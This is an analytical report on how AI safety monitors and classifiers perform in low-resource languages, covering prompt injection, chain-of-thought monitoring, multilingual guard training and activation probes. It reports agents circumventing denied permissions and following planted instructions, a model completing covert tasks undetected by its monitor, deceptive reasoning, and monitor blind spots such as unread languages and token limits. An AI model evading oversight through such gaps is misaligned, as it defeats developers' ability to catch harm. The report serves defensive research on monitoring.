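**Retrieved documents** can contain instructions that try to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. On a harder set from Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0%. Both results measure the agent's own resistance and don't show whether a separate monitor would detect the attacks. A monitor that can't read Amharic can't tell whether an Amharic web page contains an instruction to forward the user's email. Treating all unfamiliar text as suspicious doesn't solve this, because it also blocks harmless text, as happened with the filters that blocked most harmless Bengali queries.

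**Tool outputs** include error messages, which are often in English, and spreadsheets, emails and customer records in whatever language the organization uses. Some contain limits that the agent should respect. When GPT-6 Astra encountered a warning or a denied permission in one of OpenAI's tests, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor has to understand the warning to recognize that the agent is trying to get around it.

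These outputs can also be very long. In one analysis, Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. With GPT-5's tokenizer, that much Amharic would hold about as much content as 2,700 tokens of English, so a monitor with such a limit would miss most of a long record.

**Messages between agents** became a concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI has since used a simulated message board full of improper instructions to test whether an agent will obey strangers. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none.

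Language differences could weaken monitoring even if agents weren't hiding anything. Suppose one agent reads an Amharic document with a planted instruction and passes the instruction on in English as an ordinary task. The monitor can read the English message but can't tell from it that the instruction came from a stranger's document. If the agent instead translates the document faithfully and says where it came from, the monitor can read text it would otherwise have missed.

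### Smaller gaps than on platforms?

These monitors will probably lose less accuracy in rare languages than Facebook's did, because the models behind them are much stronger. Anthropic's larger classifier started as Claude Haiku 4.5, and its main offline monitor for misaligned behaviour is now Claude Opus 4.8. On AfriGuard, general-purpose models did much better than most specialized guards in ten African languages, which suggests that a monitor based on a strong general model will start out more accurate in these languages.

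Dangerous technical content is also easier to recognize than hate speech. To recognize "Clean the cockroaches" as a call for genocide, a reader had to know the recent propaganda of one war. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any country, and they contain chemical names, quantities and formulas that change little in translation. Computer code and commands hardly change at all. While a hateful post may be only three words long, a long technical answer gives the classifier many chances to detect the danger.

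This argument is weaker for some harms that developers now monitor. Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 on influence campaigns, including adapting a government's narratives to new audiences, and judging such text takes the same local knowledge as judging hate speech. The argument is also weaker for agents, because a user's instructions and permissions are in ordinary language. Comparing one production classifier's recall on the same dangerous exchanges in English and in a language such as Amharic would settle the technical case, but nobody has published that comparison.

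### Why each miss could cost more

Platforms miss thousands of hateful posts, and most do limited harm, although some contribute to killings. Frontier safeguards face far fewer serious attempts at misuse, but one success could be catastrophic. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

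The newer model, Mythos 5.2, helps even more. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on a research task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the help was not enough to produce a workable plan.

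People who post hate speech write in the language of their intended audience, so a gap in Burmese mostly affects Myanmar. But someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model can ask in any language they can understand or have translated. Protection against them is therefore only as good as it is in the weakest language in which the model still gives useful help. Average recall barely reflects such a weakness if few requests are in that language. If recall were 50% in a language that accounts for 0.1% of harmful requests and 99% in all others, overall recall would still be 98.95%.

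A model's skill in a language limits how much harm it can do in that language. Disguising text to get past a classifier often makes the model less competent. Two such methods cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Working in a language the model knows poorly should have a similar effect. But this protection is temporary, because newer models write African languages far better than older ones did. If classifiers do not improve as quickly, the gap between the model's skill and the classifier's will widen.

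There is also evidence, unrelated to language, that monitors can miss what misaligned agents do. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, given prompts chosen to bring out its best performance, could complete a covert task while Opus 4.8 monitored it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of runs without extended reasoning and in 13.9% with it. In normal use inside the company, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate excludes any cases the monitor missed, so it is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor catches such cases.

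In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.1. That model did better on the covert tasks than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, which had gone undetected in 15% of runs when Opus 4.6 was the monitor. But Anthropic had since replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 as its main offline monitor, and it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining its oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was deployed.

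That reasoning holds only if the monitor improves along with the model in every language the agents can use. If a new monitor were better in English but no better in Amharic, a more capable model would be monitored less effectively in Amharic than its predecessor was.

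## Monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the language it reasons in

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers run monitors on this text as well as on the result. The reasoning can reveal a plan that the action alone does not. For example, copying a file may look routine until the reasoning states that the aim is to send it to someone the user never approved. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for safety, because monitors can look for the intent to misbehave when models think in human language. They also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that developers' design choices could remove the opportunity. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring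 only actions and outputs. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally.

A monitor that reads Hausa poorly will also read a model's Hausa reasoning poorly. But a model doesn't have to reason in the language of the prompt. If it reasons in English about a Hausa request, the monitor can follow that reasoning.

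### English by default

Models often reason in English whatever the language of the question. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*. They gave open-weight models 250 maths problems in English and 13 other languages, and 198 expert-level science questions translated into Danish and five Indian languages.

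When the models reasoned in the language of the question, they were most accurate in English, still strong in languages with plenty of text, and progressively worse in rarer ones. Reasoning in English instead generally gave more correct answers. This advantage grew as languages got rarer and was much larger on the science questions, although the gap was smaller for Danish than for the Indian languages. A developer who wants high scores therefore has little reason to discourage English reasoning. Training can also reinforce this tendency. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2026) found that a specialised reasoning stage in pretraining improved reasoning in English but worsened it in the other languages, while broad multilingual pretraining improved both.

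Reasoning in English also has a weakness when the question is in another language, because the model has to translate it first. One Hindi problem described a man who writes two letters a week to each of three pen pals. When a model reasoned in English, it took this to mean two letters in total and got the wrong answer, but it got the right answer when it reasoned in Hindi. Saji's team had GPT-4o mini estimate how many of one model's wrong answers came from translation mistakes.

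| Wrong answers after English reasoning | Highest share blamed on translation | Lowest share blamed on translation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 77% (low-resource languages) | 30% (high-resource languages) |
| Science questions | 44% | 33% |

These figures are rough estimates of the share of wrong answers, not of all answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with native speakers on only 77% of 150 examples. Its prompt also stated that the answer was wrong and asked whether translation had caused the error, which may have made a yes more likely.

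These mistakes can make an agent's reasoning look innocent to a monitor. Suppose a Hindi message tells an agent not to pay until Friday, but the agent's English reasoning renders it as permission to pay now. The agent will appear to be following instructions if the monitor reads only the reasoning. The monitor has to read the Hindi message too to catch the mistake.

### Training a model to reason in Greek

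Developers can change the language a model reasons in. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek when the question is Greek. They counted reasoning as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 Greek questions produced reasoning that met this threshold. Afterwards, 97% to 98% did, and the models still reasoned in English about English questions.

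The original reasoning already mixed two or more languages in one text, which is called code-switching. Only 4.2% of it was entirely in English, and in the median text a third of the letters were Greek. Alibaba's Qwen model changed language about 16 times per 100 sentences. A monitor that can read only English would therefore have missed parts of the reasoning even before anyone trained the model to use Greek.

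Much of the apparent loss in accuracy after training had to do with the form of the answers. The scores below are for the Qwen model on Greek questions.

| Qwen model | Maths | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all answers | 92.9 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Trained to reason in Greek, all answers | 83.3 | 75.8 | 37.3 |
| Original, only answers in the requested format | 96.0 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
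| Trained to reason in Greek, only answers in the requested format | 95.8 | 78.8 | 39.5 |

The remaining differences are small compared with the noise. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one training run with only the random seed changed, the average score moved by up to 7.7 points. When they varied only the language of the reasoning on the same questions, the scores differed by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Saji and colleagues did find that models performed worse when reasoning in rarer languages, but they had made the models use those languages without training them first.

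Greek is a favourable case because it already has several open models of its own, and commercial models write it well enough to have produced most of the reasoning used for training. The same method would train a model on bad reasoning if commercial models wrote the language poorly.

Even when explicitly told to think in English, the trained models did so less than half the time, and further training raised that by only about nine points. An operator who adopts such a model for Greek users may therefore be unable to get English reasoning for its monitor just by asking. Greek also needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so any token limit on the monitor covers fewer words.

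### Who can check the reasoning

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that prompting models to reason in the user's language made the reasoning more readable and easier for users to oversee, but reduced their accuracy. The same change can make oversight harder for an AI monitor trained mostly on English.

| Reader | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Hausa |
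|---|---|---|
| AI monitor trained mostly on English | Can usually follow it | May miss a harmful plan |
| Hausa speaker who knows no English | Cannot check it | Can check it, if the product displays it |

Users and monitors are good at catching different problems. A user knows what they asked for and would quickly spot the mistake about the pen pals. But if the user is the one seeking help with a weapon, letting them read the reasoning doesn't protect anyone. An agent that pursues its own goal endangers both the user and the developer, so it helps if both can read its reasoning.

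A developer can avoid some of the conflict by letting the model reason in English and showing the user a translated summary. Some products already show users a summary instead of the full reasoning. The monitor would read the original English, so a translation mistake would mislead only the user. This seems the safer default while monitors are stronger in English, although users who read only the summary have to trust that it leaves out nothing important.

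### A legibility score of zero

One proposed measure of how easy a model is to monitor strongly favors the user's side. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a language model to grade reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and "coverage" is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. (Coverage here does not mean the number of languages a monitor supports.) The paper grades reasoning only on problems that the model solved and that are hard enough to require written reasoning.

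Reasoning in a different language from the prompt gets a legibility score of 0, the same as gibberish, and a mixture of languages gets 2. In one example, an English question asks for the longest side of a triangle, and a complete and correct solution in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for completeness.

Emmons and colleagues give two reasons for being this strict. They assume that a model's first monitor is the person who wrote the prompt, reading without a translator or other tools. They also regard an unexpected change of language as an anomaly that a monitor should flag. They concede that the rule may not work for tasks that benefit from another language, such as translation, or for models whose dominant reasoning language differs from the language of the task. They suggest that a later version could accept any high-resource language.

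The second exception is a serious objection because it describes how models normally behave with rare languages. The Qwen model's mixed-language reasoning about Greek questions would score about 2 for legibility, and its all-Greek reasoning after training would score 4. A monitor that reads English better than Greek might catch less in the all-Greek reasoning, despite its higher score.

Emmons and colleagues describe legibility to people as a lower bound on how monitorable a model is in general, assuming that an AI monitor can read whatever a person can. That assumption is reasonable in English, but a native Wolof speaker may understand reasoning in Wolof that the monitor does not. In that case, even a perfect legibility score would not guarantee that the monitor can follow the reasoning. The grader that assigns the scores is also a language model, so its scores in Wolof would depend on how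 well it reads Wolof.

All five models in the paper scored above 97% for legibility. The questions came from well-known tests that are mostly in English, so the scores are little evidence of how legible the reasoning is when someone asks in another language. Even with these questions, DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

### No recall by language of reasoning

No published study appears to report a monitor's recall separately for each language of reasoning. *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested 16 models in 13 languages by adding misleading hints to questions and checking whether the models' written reasoning was honest about the hints' influence. It reports that the reasoning was deceptive 95.9% of the time, and that models had often settled on the hinted answer within the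 first 15% of the text.

That is a problem for any monitor that takes reasoning at face value, but it concerns the honesty of the text rather than a monitor's ability to read it. With the rate already so close to 100%, one language could also hardly look much worse than another. Honesty may still depend on the language, since *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that both the quality of the reasoning and how far models rely on it vary between languages.

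Research on hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model has made something up, offers mixed evidence about what a recall study would find. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors' performance held steady in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, while the models' own answers got much worse. The paper's explanation is that choosing between yes and no is simpler than writing an answer. If that also applies to monitors, a monitor might cope with reasoning in a language it could barely write. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), however, a detector scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one test but did worst in Amharic. The two findings may be compatible, because Bengali and Urdu have far more text than Amharic. LLM judges, whose job is closer to a monitor's, make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

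### An experiment that would settle it

The tools for a direct measurement exist in English. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broad set of tests and a metric for how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes using such measurements to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. A version for several languages could work like this:

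1. Researchers give an agent tasks in a sealed test environment, some of which lead it to do something harmful. The environment's records show what it did, so nobody has to infer the harm from the reasoning.
2. The agent does the same tasks while reasoning in English, Swahili and Amharic. The researchers compare only tasks it completed in all three, so that a clumsier agent doesn't pass for a safer one.
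3. Professional translators put the English reasoning into Swahili and Amharic.
4. The researchers set the monitor's threshold separately for each language, so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs in each.
5. The monitor scores every run twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions.

The translations are what separate the two possible causes. These results are invented:

| What the monitor reads | Recall |
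|---|---|
| Actions and original English reasoning | 90% |
| Actions and the same reasoning, translated into Amharic | 80% |
| Actions and reasoning the agent wrote in Amharic | 65% |
| Actions only, from the Amharic runs | 50% |

The monitor loses 10 points because it reads Amharic less well, and another 15 because the agent reasons differently in Amharic, perhaps by writing less. Training the monitor better in Amharic would mainly address the first loss. The reasoning is still useful, since the monitor scores 15 points higher with it than with the actions alone.

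About 200 harmful runs per language would usually be enough to distinguish 90% recall from 80%. Researchers create the harmful cases themselves, so they need speakers of each language only for translation. A developer that already runs such tests in English could add a few languages at modest cost.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

Even a monitor that reads every language perfectly can catch only what a model writes down, and models need to write down less than they used to. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected. It based this on its own tests (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

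In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

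The trend will be hard to stop because it comes with better models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing out their steps. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Better language coverage helps a monitor less when fewer harmful plans appear in an agent's written reasoning. Suppose 90% of harmful plans appear there, and a monitor recognises half of those in Amharic. Raising its recognition rate from 50% to 90% would catch 36 more of every 100 harmful plans. If only 40% of plans appeared in the reasoning, the same improvement would catch 16 more.

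AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. An agent that sabotages a project over several days probably has to write a lot down, so making monitors read more languages is still worthwhile for such cases.

If models show less of their reasoning, the gap between languages in how well monitors work could also widen. When a model reasons in English about an Amharic request, the monitor gets a partial translation of what is happening. Without that reasoning, the monitor has only the model's actions, the user's messages and the retrieved documents, and the last two may be entirely in Amharic.

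## Attempts to extend a monitor to more languages

The most direct way to extend a monitor to a new language is to train it on labelled examples in that language. AfriGuard's small guard learned ten African languages this way, but few developers will pay for labelled examples in a hundred. Messages can instead be translated into English before the monitor reads them, but the translator's mistakes can then mislead the monitor. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to teach a monitor a low-resource language using related languages, machine translators, or large models that can already read it.

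### Training on 13 languages to reach 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard that supports 100 languages after safety training in only 13. They started from XLM-R, an open model that had already learned 100 languages from general text, and translated the MultiJail prompts into all of them. XLM-R turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and averaging those lists over all the prompts gives one point per language. A clustering algorithm then sorted the points into eight groups. (The paper's stated reason for choosing eight can't be right as written. It says that "inertia" peaked there, but inertia measures the spread within groups and is highest when there is only one.)

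From each group, they picked one or two languages they considered well resourced, including Hindi, Arabic, Finnish and Swahili. They machine-translated about 30,000 English safety examples into these languages and trained XLM-R on the translations. They hoped that a guard trained to recognize a threat in Hindi would also recognize it in Marathi, because XLM-R represents the two languages similarly.

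The larger version of the guard had an average F1 of 86.3 in English. In 11 languages with no safety training, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese), with Hausa at 83.9. Bansal and Mishra also checked whether training on the target language itself would have done better. In Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored 86.1 and the Sindhi-trained model scored 85.6. Adding machine-translated training data may therefore help very little when a low-resource language has no other data.

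There is less evidence that the groups themselves matter.

| Safety training in | F1 on six Indic languages | F1 on six East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Hindi outperformed Chinese by 3.6 points in Hindi's group, but Chinese outperformed Hindi by only 0.8 points in Chinese's group. Adding a language from the other group helped in both cases. Using several different languages may matter more than choosing them by cluster. A comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages would test this.

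The averages also make the guard look more consistent across languages than it is. Three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower the score. Half of the prompts in JailbreakBench are harmless, and a program that flags everything would score 66.7 on it. The larger guard scored 78.1 on JailbreakBench in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai.

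These tests were machine-translated too. On IndicSafe, a set with local safety labels in Indian languages, the guard scored 81.8 on the original text and 84.9 on an English translation. PolyGuard's 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 91.4 on the same translation, so translating first and using a stronger guard worked better here than running a small guard on the original. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set about cultural harms, the larger version of the guard scored 56.8 and the smaller version scored 69.4. A guard that supports only English scored 67.4 on it, which suggests that the text was in English and that the difficulty was cultural.

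### Translating the training set into 46 languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard whose developers translated the training data into every language they wanted to support. They began with written rules divided into 2,940 narrow topics. For each harmful topic, language models wrote harmful requests and matching harmless ones that use the same vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a fire investigator's question about accelerants. The dataset has 1.26 million examples, 8.4% of them in seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Somali.

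The harmless requests need to be translated too. For an early version of the guard, the developers translated only the harmful ones, and the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

Translation errors were hardest to catch in the lowest-resource languages. One model refused in Swahili to translate a passage, and the refusal went into the data as a harmless prompt because the filter looked for refusals in English. Another model produced repetitive text in over 27% of its Yoruba output. The developers added filters for both problems. They also had a language model check that each harmful request was still harmful after translation, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. They switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so these languages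 get less quality control than Spanish.

The developers also held back part of the data in each language, from 10% in well-resourced languages to 70% in the scarcest, to measure how well the guard generalizes. This left the least training data in the languages that already had little. That would be reasonable if it produced good measurements, but the published results have no row for African languages.

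| Language group | False-positive rate, 0.8B model | Harmful requests missed, 0.8B model | False-positive rate, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% |

The last two groups probably contain one language each. The report's overall averages match these rows exactly if the test was PolyGuard's 17-language benchmark, which includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and only one Southeast Asian language, Thai. In that case, there are no figures for Bengali, Tamil or Burmese either.

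A guard that blocks two thirds of harmless requests in Hindi is unusable, no matter how few harmful ones it misses. The cause of this high false-positive rate is still unknown. The report attributes it to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 45.4% of the English data. But that share was even lower, at 25.4%, in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false-positive rate was about a third as high.

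### A classifier for one city

In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a monitor meant to cover the way people write in Singapore. The team, mostly from the government's technology agency, had also built the RabakBench test. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that reflects its meaning. They left that model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. Retraining the classifier takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

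The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models labelled them, chosen from six candidates because their labels agreed most closely with those of six people. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3. Adding public English datasets raised it only to 81.5, and training on those datasets alone gave 45.3.

On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, 87.8 in Chinese, 78.4 in Malay and 66.6 in Tamil. Its training data had no Chinese, Malay or Tamil except for words mixed into Singlish, so nearly all of its ability in those languages came from the embedding model. When the team changed only the embedding model, to one of Cohere's, the Tamil score fell to 3.8, while Singlish fell only to 61.1. An operator who changes embedding models could therefore make a monitor ineffective in one language without noticing,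 unless someone retests each language.

A classifier trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil test, but adding GPT-4o mini's Malay and Tamil translations to the training data lowered the score to 23.1. The score fell even though GPT-4o mini, given more guidance, had also translated the test. After reading some of the training translations, the team suspected that the model had softened the abuse or missed its context. The same problem could affect CREST and HaloGuard, which both depend on translated training data, although their material is mainly requests and conversations, which are probably easier to translate than insults full of slang.

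Native annotators helped put together another 391 test cases. LionGuard 2 beat its nearest rival by 8.3% in Malay and 2.4% in Chinese, but its Tamil results were only moderate. Singapore's government already offers the classifier to its agencies. Its weak point is its dependence on an embedding model that OpenAI controls, since an update could force the team to retrain and retest the classifier.

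### Finding a layer that languages share

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, took their numbers from inside the language model they were guarding, which makes their classifier a probe. A language model represents a text differently at each of its layers, and in some layers a sentence and its translation look much alike. To find the best layer, the team compared English sentences with their translations and with unrelated foreign sentences:

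U = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

In Llama 3.3 70B, U was highest at layer 57 of 81. A classifier reading that layer averaged 73.4% accuracy on four toxicity tests, compared with 59% to 68% for three other layers.

Verma and colleagues built their probe from only 2,800 English examples. They translated these into 52 other languages with Google Translate, added 20 artificial encodings of English, and trained on half of the resulting 73 "languages". The probe was 81.9% accurate on the other half, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard after they fine-tuned it on the same training languages. Like Anthropic's probe, theirs adds almost no delay.

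Accuracy was lower on two existing toxicity datasets, at 68.7% on Thai tweets and 73.1% in Ukrainian, where PolyGuard did slightly better. The probe's 93.8% on MultiJail is less informative because that set contains only harmful prompts and can't be used to measure false alarms. The method also depends on the underlying model. The probe was generally worse at detecting harm in languages where Llama was worse at telling positive from negative reviews.

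### Models that detect harm and answer anyway

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may not have represented the harm internally, or it may have done so and still not refused. Both failures produce a harmful answer, but a probe could still catch the request in the second case. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish the two failures in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

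The test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. The languages were ranked by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the six with less than 0.1% were classed as low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Harmful prompts refused | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
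| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

In the low-resource languages, the models refused about 10% of harmless prompts. Qwen did worst in Amharic, refusing 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones.

To look for a signal of harm, the researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of every prompt. They averaged these separately over harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages, and took the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction":

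v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here each μ is an average, and the division scales v to length 1. A new prompt's score is h · v, where h is the model's activations on that prompt. A high score means the model represents the prompt more like the harmful prompts.

The direction came only from high-resource languages, but it also ranked prompts well in the others. Its AUC, which measures this ranking, was over 85% in most languages and far above the 50% expected from guessing even in the weakest case. It was sometimes high in languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. Strengthening the direction inside the model made the model refuse more often, and removing it made the model refuse less often, so the direction influences the model's behaviour.

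Harmful prompts did, however, score lower in low-resource languages. Many fell short of the range in which the models usually refuse.

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion, which is that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The signal can still be weaker than in English. The prompts may also have been easy to separate, because the harmful ones came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The direction could therefore partly reflect topic or style. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests from the same scenario, as in AfriGuard, would be a harder test. Google Translate produced all the text in the low-resource languages.

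### A new threshold from 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues then turned the signal into a classifier that could correct the model's behaviour:

1. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, which gives every prompt ten scores instead of one.
2. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the ten scores and adds them up. It learned from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each high-resource language, plus 32 of each in the target language.
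3. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training examples.
4. If a new prompt scored above the threshold, they strengthened the harm signal inside the model so that it would refuse. Otherwise they removed the signal so that it would answer.

The score is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods of steering a model through its activations, and they received the same 64 examples.

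| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New method, plus 32 target-language examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The repair beat CAST and AdaSteer by a wide margin partly because both did badly. CAST did no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer did much worse because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues had adapted both methods to this data themselves. The repair's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is a better measure of how well it works.

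The average hides a large difference between models.

| Difference between refusal rates | No intervention | High-resource examples only | Plus 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of the intervention's benefit without any examples in the target language. Llama did worse than with no intervention until it was given such examples. A developer who calibrated only on well-resourced languages would have to test in low-resource languages to know which result to expect.

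The 64 examples also helped to fit the regression, so not all of the gain came from moving the threshold. A simpler experiment kept the original single direction and changed only the threshold. Setting it with one or two target-language examples per class was often enough to improve F1.

Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. With Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 when the examples came from the language being tested and 0.908 when they came from a different one. With Llama, the same change lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.628. The researchers found no consistent pattern by script or language family, so an operator can't assume that Swahili examples will improve a monitor's performance in Yoruba.

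### What this implies for probes

The findings are more encouraging for probes than for refusals. A probe only has to flag a request, and other software can then block it even if the model would not have refused. In Amharic, the new classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, yet Qwen still answered most of them after the intervention. Across the six languages, the classifier flagged 84.5% of harmful prompts for Qwen, 90.6% for Gemma and 67.9% for Llama. For Qwen and Llama, but not Gemma, this is more than double the model's own refusal rate.

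Those figures come from a threshold chosen on a roughly balanced mix of harmful and harmless examples, and that threshold would be far too lax for real traffic. Thirty-two harmless examples are too few to set a strict one, because even if a probe flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples without a single false flag. An operator can collect these fairly easily, since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. The harmful examples can come from translations that a speaker of the language has checked.

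Whether a new threshold helps depends on which scores have shifted. In the invented languages below, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the English threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Average score, harmful | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AUC | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92% |
| Recall at the English threshold | 95% | 37% | 37% |
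| Recall after resetting to 1% false positives | 95% | 95% | 37% |

With the English threshold, recall looks equally bad in B and C. In B, all the scores are lower by the same amount, so lowering the threshold restores the lost recall. In C, only the harmful scores have dropped, so the threshold can't be lowered without exceeding the 1% limit on false positives. At that limit the probe would miss nearly two thirds of the harm in C, despite a respectable AUC of 92%.

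In Gemma, mainly the scores for harmful requests moved, which is closer to C. A probe used as a first stage can flag more harmless requests, because a second classifier checks what it flags. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. If the probe in C could flag 5.5% of harmless requests, its recall would rise to about 66%.

A developer could run this check on a production probe by scoring translated dangerous exchanges alongside ordinary traffic in each language. If recall stays low at every threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate, the probe needs more training data. Customers can't run the check on a closed model because they don't have its activations. The three models are small and date from 2024. Frontier models understand rare languages much better, so their scores may shift less.

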